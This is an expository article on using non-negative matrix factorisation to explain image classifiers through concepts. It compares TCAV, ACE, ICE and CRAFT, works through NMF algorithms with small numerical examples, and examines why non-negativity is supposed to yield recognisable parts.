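# Non-negative matrix factorisation for explaining image classifiers through concepts

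## Image classifiers, activations and concept-based explanation

Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) approximates a table of non-negative numbers as the product of two smaller non-negative tables. Since about 2018, researchers have applied it to image classifiers, which assign a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "zebra" or "police van". Before it outputs a class, a classifier computes many thousands of internal numbers that people cannot interpret directly. NMF condenses them into a few recurring patterns, or concepts, which a person can inspect as fragments of pictures, such as a wheel, a patch of fur or a stretch of asphalt. This use of NMF is part of concept-based explanation, a field that grew out of dissatisfaction with heatmaps, which only highlight the important regions of a picture.

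### From pixels to a prediction

The classifiers discussed here are mostly convolutional neural networks. A convolutional layer slides a small window of learned weights, called a kernel, across its input. At each position, it multiplies the numbers under the window by the weights and adds up the results. Each kernel therefore produces a grid of numbers, which are high where the input resembles the pattern in the weights. A layer has many kernels, so each position has a list of numbers, one per kernel. These numbers are the activations, and each place in the list is a channel. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), an interactive article on visualising networks, pictures a layer's activations as a cube, with two dimensions for the position in the image and the third for the channel.

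*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) describes ResNet-50, a network that appears throughout the literature on concepts. It turns an image of 224 × 224 pixels into a grid of 112 × 112 positions, then 56 × 56, 28 × 28, 14 × 14 and finally 7 × 7, while the number of channels rises from 64 to 2,048. The last grid holds 100,352 activations, only a third fewer than the 150,528 colour values in the original image. Each of its 49 positions corresponds to a patch of 32 × 32 pixels, but the activations there depend on a wider area because the windows of successive layers overlap.

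Between convolutions the network applies the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Without a non-linear step like this, a stack of convolutions would be equivalent to a single linear operation. Each block of ResNet-50 adds its input back to its output, and He and colleagues put a ReLU after that addition, so every activation leaving a block is zero or positive, as NMF requires. Some newer networks replace ReLU with GELU, a smooth variant that lets small negative values through, so the method does not apply to them without modification.

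The network still has to get from the last grid to one score per class. Global average pooling, which *Network In Network* (2013) introduced, takes the mean of each channel over all positions, so that 49 numbers become one and the whole grid shrinks to a list of 2,048. All information about position disappears at this point. A dense layer then computes, for each class c, a weighted sum of the pooled values F_k plus a constant:

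z_c = Σ_k w_kc F_k + b_c

These sums, called logits, can be any size and either positive or negative. The last step, softmax, turns them into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials. For example, logits of 5, 3 and 1 become 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016.

### Encoder, head and A = SP + E

Because a network is a chain of layers, it can be split at any point into an encoder g, which contains the layers before the split, and a head h, which contains the layers after it. The prediction for an image x is then h(g(x)), and g(x) is the set of activations to be explained.

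Where to cut the network matters a good deal. Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020) cut after the last convolutional block in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, which introduced the method known as ICE. Late layers respond to objects and their parts, while early ones respond to edges and textures. A late cut also leaves a simple head. They remove the softmax so that the output is a logit, which leaves only pooling and a dense layer. This head is linear, so a given change in the activations moves the logit by the same amount whatever the image. An earlier cut leaves ReLUs in the head, so the effect of the same change can depend on the image.

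To factorise the activations, ICE lays them out as a table A with one row for each position in each image and one column for each channel. Fifty images in ResNet-50 give 2,450 rows of 2,048 numbers. The factorisation then has the form

A = SP + E

where S and P contain no negative numbers. Each row of P is a concept direction, a fixed pattern across the channels. Each entry of S is a concept score, the strength of one concept in one row of A. The product SP is the reconstruction, meaning the activations rebuilt from the concepts alone, and the residual E is whatever the concepts fail to capture. CRAFT, the other main method, has the same form, but Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, fill the rows of A with pooled activations from crops of images instead of single positions.

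### Heatmaps, and the astronaut with a shovel

Heatmaps, also called saliency maps or attribution maps, came first, and *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) ranks them as the most prevalent way to show which image regions mattered. Some methods compute the gradient of a logit with respect to each pixel, which measures how fast the logit would change if the pixel changed slightly. Others perturb parts of the image and record how the score changes.

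Class activation mapping, from Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, is the easiest to follow, and its formula also exposes the weakness of the genre. Pooling and the dense layer are both linear, so their order does not matter. One can apply the class weights at each position first,

M_c(i, j) = Σ_k w_kc a_k(i, j)

where a_k(i, j) is the activation of channel k at position (i, j), and average over positions afterwards. The result is the same logit, apart from the constant. The values M_c(i, j) form a 7 × 7 map of how much each position contributed to class c, and enlarging the map to the size of the image gives the heatmap.

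However, the sum runs over all 2,048 channels. Suppose that at one position a channel for fur contributes 5 and a channel for grass contributes 1, and that at another position the values are reversed. Both positions get a 6 and the same colour. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* criticises saliency maps in general for aggregating over channels, because a reader cannot tell which detectors mattered at a given position. Fel and colleagues similarly say that heatmaps show where the model looks but not what it sees.

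In an example from the CRAFT paper, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, classified a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as "shovel". An ordinary heatmap marks the regions that influenced the prediction but doesn't explain the error. CRAFT attributes the prediction mainly to two concepts and locates each in the picture. One is "dirt", which is common in photographs of shovels. The other is "ski pants", which people tend to wear when they shovel snow from a driveway, and which the legs of a spacesuit apparently resemble. This account of the mistake is far more satisfying, but it rests on human interpretation of image crops, including the labels "dirt" and "ski pants" and the story about driveways. The example, a single, well-chosen picture, shows what sort of information a concept adds but can't establish that the information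 is right.

There is firmer evidence against heatmaps, although it concerns a slightly different fault. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each image, sometimes the wrong one. They tested the networks on pictures without captions to find out whether each relied on the object or the caption. They then showed saliency maps to 50 people and asked how important the object and the caption had been. The maps conveyed the right answer 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and people were about as confident when wrong as when right. The object and the caption were in different parts of the picture, so the two kinds of map tested failed to show where the important evidence was, the one thing heatmaps are supposed to be good at.

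It is not settled that the missing "what" is the main problem. The doctoral thesis *Sparks of Explainability Recent Advancements in Explaining Large Vision Models* (Fel, 2024) found that heatmaps were of little use to real users in complex scenarios but sufficient for spotting biases in simpler ones. It offered two hypotheses. The first, which concept methods assume, is that heatmaps reveal too little. The second is that the models reason so differently from people that a better display would help only to a limited extent.

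### TCAV: a direction from labelled examples

In the same paper, Kim and colleagues proposed an alternative, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). The user picks a concept, such as stripes, and collects pictures that show it and a set of random pictures. The encoder converts both sets into activations, and each image's whole grid is flattened into one long vector. A linear classifier then learns a flat boundary that separates the two sets in the space of activations. The concept activation vector is the direction perpendicular to that boundary, pointing towards the striped examples. TCAV's importance score for "zebra" depends on whether a small step in this direction raises the zebra logit.

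For the class "dumbbell", only 30 images per concept from a search engine were enough to find that "arms" mattered more than the other concepts tested. This was in line with earlier visualisations of the network's dumbbell class, which showed an arm attached to the dumbbell. To check what a direction has captured, one can sort new pictures by their similarity to it. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a direction for "CEO", pinstripes ranked highest.

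Training yields a direction for any set of pictures, even if they have nothing in common. The method therefore repeats the training, typically 500 times with new random pictures, and rejects a concept if its scores do not differ consistently from 0.5, the value that would indicate no relation to the class. This test removed a "dotted" concept that had scored highly for zebras.

A larger limitation is that TCAV tests only the concepts that somebody thinks to propose. This is fine, even an advantage, for an auditor with a specific suspicion. For example, TCAV showed that the concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", a link worth testing directly. It would not have helped much with the astronaut, because few people would have thought to collect images of ski pants.

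### ACE: concepts without labels

*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduces ACE, a method for finding concepts without a person choosing them. ACE takes 50 images of one class and uses a standard algorithm, SLIC, to cut each into segments of similar colour and texture. It cuts each image three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, to capture objects, parts and textures. It enlarges each segment to the full input size, fills the surroundings with uniform grey and runs the result through the encoder. K-means, an algorithm that groups points around a chosen number of centres, sorts the activations into 25 clusters. ACE keeps the 40 segments nearest to each centre, then drops clusters that have very few members or come from only one or a few images. It passes each remaining cluster to TCAV in place of examples collected by a person.

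ACE's results were good enough to shape later research. Thirty people were asked to pick the odd one out of six image segments, and they succeeded 99% of the time with ACE's concepts and 97% with concepts that humans had labelled. For police vans, the lettering on the vehicle was important to the classifier, but the asphalt was not. For basketball, the most important concept was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. ACE found this without anyone having to suspect jerseys in advance, and when the researchers inspected 50 training images, 48 contained a jersey.

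Most of the later criticism concerns the segments. *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (2023) objects that SLIC ignores the model, so a segment need not correspond to anything the model treats as a unit. *Post-hoc Self-explanation of CNNs* (2026) goes further, arguing that ACE explains regions of images rather than concepts inside the network, and that an encoder trained on full scenes is likely to behave abnormally on isolated crops. The grey filling makes this worse because a wheel on a grey field is unlike anything in the training set, and some of the resulting activations may reflect the grey. CRAFT avoids the filling by using plain rectangular crops, which resemble those already used in modern training. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) keeps the masks but adds an architecture-specific mechanism to reduce the noise they introduce.

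ACE also discards most of its segments. Fifty images at 145 segments each make about 7,250 segments, of which at most 1,000 (25 clusters of 40) survive the first round of pruning. The loss is less drastic than it sounds, because the three segmentations cover the same pixels. Ghorbani and colleagues prune because grass that appears in one photograph of a police van is not part of what police vans have in common. That seems right for describing the class, but it doesn't account for how the network scored that particular photograph, because the grass went into the score too.

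K-means also puts every segment in exactly one cluster, so it cannot represent an activation as a mixture of concepts. A segment that shows half a wheel and some road must count as either wheel or road, and each concept is scored as either present or absent. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, see one benefit in this restriction, since replacing an activation with the centre of its cluster keeps it close to values that the network produces.

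Zhang and colleagues' main objection to ACE is that it works in only one direction. It extracts concepts from the model but gives no practical way to get from those concepts back to a prediction. The encoder processes each segment separately on a grey background, so the segments' activations do not add up to those of the original image, and many of the segments have been discarded. Nobody can therefore check how much of the model's behaviour the concepts account for. The problem comes from using segments rather than from clustering. K-means can also be written as A = SP + E, with a single 1 in each row of S and zeros elsewhere, and it can be run on the activations of whole images. ICE does not use segments, and its use of NMF lets each row of S combine several concepts in different amounts.

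## Finding concepts by factorising activations

To find these combinations, NMF looks for two non-negative tables whose product comes as close as possible to the activations. The usual measure of closeness is the sum of squared errors over all entries:

minimise ‖A − SP‖² = Σ_ij (A_ij − (SP)_ij)², with S ≥ 0 and P ≥ 0

The user chooses the rank r, which is the number of concepts. At rank 10, the table that ICE builds from fifty images shrinks from about five million numbers to 24,500 scores and ten directions of 2,048 numbers each, together less than 1% of the original. Lee and Seung observe in *Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization* that a few directions can approximate many rows only if they capture structure the rows share, and this is the only reason to expect the procedure to produce concepts.

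Choosing r is hard. In *The Why and How of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, Gillis (2014) lists three common approaches: trial and error, checking how quickly the table's singular values fall off, and expert knowledge. Expert knowledge works for a satellite image, where an analyst may know roughly how many materials are on the ground, but nobody knows how many concepts a classifier has for "zebra". Zhang and colleagues tried values from 5 to 50 in steps of 5, and CRAFT's software defaults to 20.

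The objective also does not include the head or any class. An error of 1 in a channel that does not affect the class score increases the objective as much as an error of 1 in a channel that determines the prediction. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* suggests fitting the gradients instead to show what would change the network's behaviour, or the attributions to show what caused it. ICE and CRAFT both fit the activations and estimate importance afterwards, so a concept can be prominent in the factorisation but irrelevant to the prediction.

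### Four positions and two concepts

Suppose that a layer has only three channels and that an image has four positions.

| Position | Activations | Score for (2, 1, 0) | Score for (0, 1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 2) | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | (2, 2, 2) | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | (4, 2, 0) | 2 | 0 |

The directions (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 2) reconstruct all twelve activations with zero residual. If the first direction is grass and the second is fur, then position 1 shows grass, position 2 shows fur, position 3 shows both, and position 4 shows grass at double strength. Channel 2 responds to both grass and fur, so it can't be used alone to tell them apart, but the pattern across channels can.

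### Solving one half at a time

With real activations, finding the best S and P together is hard. Gillis notes that NMF is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. The better of two methods that Gillis cites for finding an exact factorisation needs on the order of (mn)^(r²) operations for a table of m rows and n columns and r concepts. For fifty images and ten concepts, the number of operations has about 670 digits.

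The error is not convex (bowl-shaped) in S and P together. For example, the number 1 can be written as a product s × p with s = 2 and p = 0.5, or with s = 0.5 and p = 2, and both have zero error. Halfway between these solutions, s and p are both 1.25 and their product is 1.56, so the error is above zero. A convex function can't rise between two perfect solutions like this. As Lee and Seung point out, however, the error is convex in S alone and in P alone, and nearly all algorithms exploit this by alternating between the two.

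The algorithm first holds P fixed and solves for S. Each row of A then gives a separate non-negative least-squares problem, which is to find the r non-negative scores that bring the mixture of directions closest to that row. Standard methods solve these problems reliably. Fifty images give 2,450 of them, with ten unknowns each. The algorithm then holds S fixed and solves for P, which splits in the same way into 2,048 problems, one per channel. Neither step can increase the error, because each can keep the old values. The algorithm repeats the two steps until the error stops falling.

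If the directions in the example start as (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the best scores for the four positions are (2, 0), (0, 2), (2, 2) and (4, 0). These reproduce channels 1 and 3 but give zero for channel 2, where the actual values are 1, 1, 2 and 2, so the squared error is 1 + 1 + 4 + 4 = 10. The next step keeps these scores fixed and solves for the directions. Channel 2 is exactly half of the first column of scores (2, 0, 2, 4) plus half of the second (0, 2, 2, 0), so the new directions are (1, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5, 1), and the error is zero. These directions are half as long as those in the table and the scores are twice as large, so the product is the same.

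One round was enough because the example is easy and the guess was lucky. Channel 1 belongs only to grass and channel 3 only to fur. Real activations take many rounds, and the result depends on the starting guess. The CRAFT paper states that alternation will eventually reach a local minimum. Gillis makes the weaker claim that it will reach a stationary point, where the slope of the error no longer indicates any way to improve. A stationary point may not be the best solution, even compared with nearby ones.

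In practice, many programs do not solve each half exactly. They update one concept at a time, for which there is a simple formula. With s_k for the column of scores of concept k and p_k for its direction, the update is

s_k ← max(0, (A − Σ_{j≠k} s_j p_j) p_kᵀ / ‖p_k‖²)

This update subtracts what the other concepts already explain, measures how much of the remainder lies along p_k, and replaces any negative result with zero. The update for p_k has the same form. *Introduction to Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2017) describes a few passes of this kind as working extremely well. The Kempner Institute's *Non-Negative Matrix Factorization (NMF)*, the documentation of a software library for extracting concepts, calls this solver HALS and describes it as usually giving the best reconstruction of the library's four solvers. ICE uses scikit-learn, a general-purpose Python library whose NMF solver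 belongs to the same family. Fel and colleagues wrote their own solver for CRAFT so that they could differentiate through the factorisation, which lets them trace a concept score back to pixels.

### Multiplicative updates

Lee and Seung's own algorithm is the classic alternative, and it is remarkably short. It multiplies every entry of S and P by a ratio:

S ← S ∘ (A Pᵀ) / (S P Pᵀ)

P ← P ∘ (Sᵀ A) / (Sᵀ S P)

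Here ∘ and / work entry by entry. For a concept score, the numerator measures how well the actual activations match the concept's direction, and the denominator measures how well the current reconstruction matches it. If the reconstruction contains too little of the concept, the ratio exceeds 1 and the score rises.

Position 4 in the table has activations (4, 2, 0). With the correct directions but a wrong guess of (1, 1) for its scores, the reconstruction is (2, 2, 2). For grass, the actual activations give 4 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 10 and the reconstruction gives 6, so the score rises to 1.67. For fur, the values are 2 and 6, so the score drops to 0.33. Further updates move the scores closer to the correct values, (2, 0). Because the ratios are never negative, the scores stay non-negative without any extra step. The method also has no step size to tune.

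Lee and Seung proved that these updates never increase the error, but they wrongly concluded that repeating them is guaranteed to lead to a locally optimal factorisation. Because the updates multiply each entry, an entry that reaches zero stays there even if raising it would reduce the error. In the previous example, both initial directions, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), have a zero in channel 2. Alternating least squares recovered from this in one round, but the multiplicative updates can never put anything into channel 2, so their error never falls below 10. Although starting from positive numbers avoids this, Gillis warns that entries can still shrink to zero along the way. There are simple remedies, such as resetting a stuck entry to a small positive number. *A Multilevel Approach For Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2010) adds that the updates converge relatively slowly. Much of their popularity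 probably comes from each one fitting on a single line of code.

### From satellite images to feature maps

According to Gillis, Paatero and Tapper introduced NMF in 1994, and interest grew after an article by Lee and Seung in 1999. Researchers used it to split photographs of faces into features such as noses and moustaches, and collections of documents into topics. Gillis's third example, hyperspectral imaging, is the closest to how NMF was later applied to classifiers. A hyperspectral camera records 100 to 200 wavelengths at each pixel. If a pixel covers 30% grass and 70% road, its spectrum is roughly 0.3 times the grass spectrum plus 0.7 times the road spectrum. NMF recovers the spectrum of each material and the amount of it in each pixel.

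The same factorisation can be applied to a network's activations, with positions in place of pixels and channels in place of wavelengths. For light, a physical model of what the camera measures justifies the addition. But a network passes its input through dozens of non-linear steps, so its activations for grass and fur together need not equal the sum of its activations for each. Whether they do is an empirical question, and the size of the residual is only a partial check, because a factorisation with enough directions can fit almost any data.

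Two teams brought NMF to image classifiers in 2018. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, published in March, applied it to one image at a time. The paper flattened the cube of activations into a table of positions and channels and used the groups that NMF produced as the elements of an interactive display. It argued that each image needs its own groups and that reusing them on another image would not be effective.

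Collins, Achanta and Süsstrunk (2018), in *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery*, stacked the tables of several images and factorised them together, so that all the images shared the same directions. They believed that nobody had applied NMF to a pre-trained network's activations before, so the two groups seem to have had the idea independently. Their method doesn't need class labels or use the head. It passes a set of images through a network such as VGG-19 up to the last convolutional layer, then factorises the activations with the multiplicative updates. Each column of S holds one concept's score at every position in every image, and rearranging the column into grids gives a heatmap of that concept for each image.

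Collins and colleagues increased the rank step by step on photographs of a gymnast. With one concept, the map covered most of the body. Two concepts separated the midsection from the limbs, three separated arms from legs, and the fourth picked out the beam. Sets of as few as five images gave sensible parts, even for pyramids and the Taj Mahal, which are not among the classes the network had learned. This is impressive for a method that uses no labels, although the maps are coarse. They also compared the single-concept map with hand-drawn outlines of the object, scoring the overlap from 0 to 100. After a step to sharpen the edges, the method scored 76 for elephants, about level with the best specialised method, but only 51 for the Taj Mahal, where the best scored 91. These scores measure agreement with human outlines and do not show whether the network used the parts for anything.

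The approach has since spread to language models, where *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features* (2025) uses a variant that requires only the scores to be non-negative.

### How ICE extracts concepts

Like Deep Feature Factorization, ICE stacks activations into a table with one row per position, but it uses training images from a single class chosen by the user, such as "zebra". NMF then factorises the table. Zhang and colleagues reason that most positions in these images show some part of the same kind of object, such as an eye, a mouth or an ear, so the frequent directions should correspond to those parts.

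After that, P is fixed. To explain a new photograph, ICE computes its activations and solves only for the scores, which is the first half of the alternating algorithm. Each of the 49 positions gives a small least-squares problem with a single best answer, provided that no direction is a combination of the others. ICE therefore relies on reusing directions across images, which *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* advised against. The two views are compatible because the earlier article grouped locations as well as channels, and a grouping of locations is useless for another picture. ICE reuses only patterns across channels, which can carry over, at least to images of the same class.

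New images rarely fit the directions exactly. With the grass and fur directions, a new position (1, 2, 0) gets the scores 0.75 and 0.25, which reconstruct it as (1.5, 1, 0.5) and leave a residual of (−0.5, 1, −0.5). Only the tables S and P have to be non-negative, so the residual's entries can have either sign. For the position (3, 0, 0), ordinary least squares would give 1.25 for grass and −0.25 for fur. The fur score can't be negative, so it becomes zero, and the best grass score then drops from 1.25 to 1.2. The algorithm therefore has to solve the constrained problem instead of setting negative scores to zero at the end.

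A concept score measures how much of a concept is needed given the contributions of the other concepts. Refitting the model with an additional concept can therefore change the existing concepts' scores for the same picture. Zhang and colleagues describe the scores as the lengths of projections onto the concept directions, but this would be accurate only if the directions were at right angles, which NMF does not require. For example, position 2 in the table, (0, 1, 2), is pure fur and has a grass score of zero, but its projection onto the grass direction is positive because both have a positive value in channel 2.

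ICE repeats the procedure for every class. Zhang and colleagues fitted all 1,000 classes of ImageNet and the 200 classes of a data set of bird photographs, at ten different ranks, with NMF and two rival methods. The evaluation took about 1,000 hours of computing, or roughly 100 seconds per fit. Computing time is therefore no obstacle, but because each class is fitted separately, "fur" for one breed of dog and "fur" for another are different directions, and the method does not link them.

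### How CRAFT extracts concepts

CRAFT differs from ICE in which images it uses and in what each row of the matrix represents. Fel and colleagues select the images that the model assigns to the class, whatever their labels. They argue that the explanation should describe the model, not the people who labelled the data, and that using only correctly classified images would hide the model's mistakes. For example, a picture of an astronaut that the network classifies as a shovel belongs in the shovel set. This choice seems clearly better for finding errors. Users of the released software must supply suitable images themselves, though, and Fel and colleagues recommend at least 500.

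CRAFT then takes random crops from these images and enlarges each to the full input size. The default crop size in Fel and colleagues' software documentation is 64 × 64 pixels, about 8% of a 224 × 224 image. The encoder processes each crop as a complete image, and the crop's pooled activations form one row of A. NMF factorises A as before, and CRAFT illustrates each concept with the crops that score highest for it. For a new input, which may be an entire image, CRAFT keeps P fixed and solves the same non-negative least-squares problem as ICE, but only once, for the pooled activations.

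Pooling fits well with the factorisation because both are linear. The average of the four positions in the table is (2, 1.5, 1), which equals 1 × (2, 1, 0) + 0.5 × (0, 1, 2), where 1 is the average of the four grass scores and 0.5 is the average of the four fur scores. Directions that describe single positions therefore also describe pooled crops and pooled images.

Finding the directions from pooled data is harder. If every crop contained grass and fur in that same ratio, the single direction (2, 1.5, 1) would fit them all perfectly, and the table would give no sign that there were two concepts. Small crops reduce this problem because many of them show mostly one thing. They also ensure that a crop's surroundings can't affect its score. In ICE, a high score for "grass" at some position may be partly due to the animal next to it, since late activations depend on more than their own patch.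 The disadvantage of small crops is that a crop of 64 pixels is enlarged three and a half times, so the network receives its textures at an unfamiliar scale.

### Recursion

The "recursive" in CRAFT's name refers to a way of splitting a concept that people find hard to understand. Fel and colleagues argue that a classifier gradually merges the activations of a class as they approach the output, since the last layer has to separate the classes with a linear rule. Two things that were distinct in the middle of the network can therefore end up as one concept near its end. To separate them, CRAFT goes back to an earlier layer:

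1. Rank all crops by their score for the concept and keep those above the 90th percentile.
2. Compute the activations of these crops at an earlier layer.
3. Factorise the new table. Its directions are the sub-concepts.

With 5,000 crops, at most 500 enter the second factorisation. The user can repeat the procedure on any sub-concept that is still unclear. Fel and colleagues regard ordinary concept extraction as a case of the same step, because it splits images that the output layer has grouped into one class at the layer before.

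Only the crops connect a concept to its sub-concepts, so the word "decompose" overstates the link. In ResNet-50, the last block has 2,048 channels and the block group before it has 1,024, so the sub-concepts' directions cannot add up to the parent's. A crop with a high score for "parachute canopy" may also contain sky, and the second factorisation may return sky as one of its directions. The cut-off for selecting crops is also arbitrary. If a concept is present in a third of the crops, more than two-thirds of its examples never reach the second step, and the sub-concepts describe only the strongest cases.

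Collins and colleagues got from body to limbs to arms and legs by raising the rank at the same layer. This is easier than recursion and keeps all the concepts in one table, but it only works if the distinction still exists at the chosen layer, and Fel and colleagues argue that it may not. If a late layer has merged two things, the head cannot treat them differently either, because it receives only that layer's output. Recursion may then reveal how the network built the concept, and Fel and colleagues' tests with volunteers suggest that it may give people something easier to recognise, but it does not reveal a finer distinction in the final decision.

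Users have no rule for when to stop the recursion and must judge for themselves whether a concept is clear enough. The software's documentation lists recursion first among CRAFT's three ingredients but lists no function for it, so users must select the crops and refit the model themselves.

### Grass at the top and grass at the bottom

Fel and colleagues also prefer CRAFT to ICE because, they say, ICE works "at the level of convolutional kernels" and therefore finds localised concepts. Grass at the bottom of an image, for example, would count as a different concept from grass at the top. If this were true, it would be a serious defect, since ICE would need a separate copy of each concept for every part of the image.

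The factorisation does not tie a concept to a place in the image. Each row in ICE's table contains the channel values at one position but no record of where that position was, and all rows share the same P. In the four-position example, suppose position 1 is at the top of the image and position 4 is at the bottom. Their activations, (2, 1, 0) and (4, 2, 0), are multiples of the same direction, so both count as grass, with scores of 1 and 2. Swapping the two rows would swap their scores and leave the directions unchanged. Collins and colleagues call their own table, which has the same layout, a "bag of features" whose rows can be reordered without affecting the factorisation. Their gymnast example is evidence that this works in practice, because the concept for legs was found on the legs in different places in different photographs.

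This objection would hold if each image were a single row of 100,352 numbers, as in TCAV. Grass at the top and grass at the bottom would then occupy different columns, and a factorisation could easily treat them as unrelated.

ICE could still separate the two if the network responded to them differently. The same kernels run at every position, but windows near the border include artificial padding, and grass below a horse has different surroundings from grass on a distant hill. If the responses differed enough, NMF might well assign them two directions. An explanation ought to report this distinction, since it would be a fact about the model. CRAFT would be less likely to find it, because cropping and enlarging remove most of the information about where a patch of grass was.

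In *A Holistic Approach*, published after CRAFT, Fel and colleagues put the contrast more mildly. They call ICE's concepts localised because ICE factorises before pooling, and CRAFT's location-invariant because CRAFT factorises after it. This describes the scores fairly, since ICE gives each concept 49 scores per image, one for each position, while CRAFT gives it one score per crop or image. But the concept directions are independent of location in both methods. If anything, ICE's extra scores are an advantage, because they already form a rough map of the concept, whereas CRAFT has to compute its maps in a separate step.

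## Why the factors are required to be non-negative

ICE and CRAFT fill the table A differently, but both rule out negative numbers in S and P. This has a price, because a restriction can never lower the smallest achievable error. In return, it is supposed to give concepts that people can recognise. The argument has four premises:

1. Activations after a ReLU are never negative, and a positive value signals that a feature is present.
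2. The parts of an object add up and do not cancel one another.
3. Directions that can only add therefore tend to be parts.
4. People recognise parts.

ReLU activations are never negative, which is why Collins and colleagues call NMF "naturally applicable" to them. It is less obvious why allowing only addition should produce directions that correspond to parts. Suppose that one direction for faces contained both glasses and a moustache. If negative numbers were allowed, the factorisation could represent a face with glasses but no moustache by adding this direction and using another to subtract the moustache. Without negative numbers, it can't remove the moustache, so the direction is useful only for faces that have both. Separate directions for glasses and moustaches therefore usually fit better.

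Non-negative numbers add up to zero only if all of them are zero, so when an activation is zero, a perfect fit requires every concept's contribution to it to be zero. In the four-position example, position 1 has a zero in channel 3, where the fur direction has a 2, so the fur score at position 1 must be zero for a perfect fit. Zeros in the activations therefore tend to produce zeros in S and P, and each position ends up using only some of the concepts. In the CRAFT paper, Fel and colleagues credit the "strict positivity of each term" with making the result easier to interpret. The tendency towards zeros should be weaker in CRAFT than in ICE, though, because a pooled channel is zero only if it is zero at every position in the crop.

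### Parts of faces

The argument comes from Lee and Seung's *Learning the parts of objects by non-negative matrix factorization* (1999). They took 2,429 frontal photographs of faces, aligned them by hand and reduced them to 19 × 19 pixels. They then used non-negative matrix factorisation to factorise the table of pixel values with 49 directions, each of which was a small picture. They did the same with k-means and with principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method that finds the directions in which data vary most.

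K-means produced 49 whole faces. PCA produced distorted whole faces with positive and negative pixels, which have to cancel in complicated ways to form a real face. NMF produced parts of faces, with several versions of mouths, noses and other features in different places and shapes. NMF also worked on word counts from 30,991 encyclopedia articles. It put the word "lead" into two topics, one with "copper" and "steel" and the other with "person" and "rules", much as channel 2 belonged to both grass and fur.

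Lee and Seung judged by eye that the pieces matched intuitive notions of facial parts, and did not test the premise about recognition on anyone. Zhang and colleagues later tested this premise for classifiers, and their participants recognised NMF's concepts more reliably than PCA's. Lee and Seung also warned that non-negativity might not be enough for objects seen from very different viewpoints or with many moving parts, and both conditions apply to zebras in ordinary photographs.

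### Whole faces from the same method

Hoyer, in *Non-negative matrix factorization with sparseness constraints*, reproduced the facial parts on the original photographs, but the same algorithm returned whole faces on a second collection, ORL. The usual explanation is that the ORL faces are not aligned as well. NMF can find a mouth as a unit if every mouth covers the same pixels.

Hoyer's remedy was to control directly how many entries are close to zero. For a list x of n numbers, he defined

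sparseness(x) = (√n − Σ|x_i| / √(Σx_i²)) / (√n − 1)

which is 1 if a single entry is non-zero and 0 if all entries are the same size. Raising the required sparseness of the directions from 0.5 to 0.75 turned the whole ORL faces into parts. However, requiring a sparseness of 0.8 for the scores instead, on the well-aligned photographs, produced whole faces even there. If each face may use only a few directions, each direction has to cover more of the face. All of these factorisations were non-negative, so non-negativity alone does not decide whether the result consists of parts.

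Non-negativity may not be necessary for finding parts either. *Deep Learning of Part-based Representation of Data Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2016) also found no parts when it applied NMF to the ORL faces. It found them with an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input from an internal code, whose training penalised negative weights but still allowed them. The autoencoder's reconstruction error on test faces was 5.5, compared with 7.6 for NMF.

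The alignment problem does not carry over to ICE in the same form, because the columns of its table are channels, not pixels. But this also means that a "part" in ICE is a group of channels that are active together, rather than a group of neighbouring pixels that anyone can see is a mouth, as in the face experiment. Such a group of channels could correspond to a wheel, a colour, a type of background or nothing that has a name.

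### The missing snout

The first premise leaves out evidence from absence. A doctor may rule out a disease because a symptom is missing, and a classifier can likewise use the absence of a concept as evidence. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) defines a channel as encoding the absence of a concept if adding the concept to the image lowers the channel's activation. Such a channel needs a negative weight on whatever detects the concept and a positive input from something else. For example, a channel could compute max(0, setter snout − spaniel snout). If the setter snout has strength 3, the channel outputs 3 when there is no spaniel snout and 1 when there is a spaniel snout of strength 2. The output is never negative, but it partly encodes the absence of a spaniel.

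To find out whether real networks do this, Hesse and colleagues took the 100 images that activated each final-layer channel most and pasted a 48 × 48 pixel patch into a random corner of each. In ResNet-50, the average activation was 0.18 without a patch and 0.16 with a random patch. It fell to 0.03 with a patch chosen because it activated the channel least. In VGG19, the corresponding values were 2.98, 2.68 and 0.94.

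This is also a problem for the premise that parts add. If activations were sums of non-negative contributions from the things in a picture, adding a thing could only raise them or leave them unchanged. A patch also covers part of the picture, but the random patches control for that and had little effect. NMF can still fit the lowered activations by lowering a concept's score, but the score then falls even though the setter's snout is still in the picture.

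Hesse and colleagues selected the patches for their effect, so the experiment does not measure how often such suppression occurs in ordinary photographs. They did find qualitative evidence that patches from similar classes, such as another breed of dog, tended to suppress the channels that mattered for particular classes.

Their experiment with skin lesions shows why a user might care. They trained a network on images in which every benign lesion had a colourful patch beside it and no malignant one did. They then discouraged the network from using the patch as evidence for "benign", which is a standard correction. The corrected network still recognised only 17% of malignant lesions with a patch, compared with 88% of those without one. It had learned to treat a missing patch as a sign of malignancy. When they discouraged this as well, the network recognised 43% of the malignant lesions with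 a patch.

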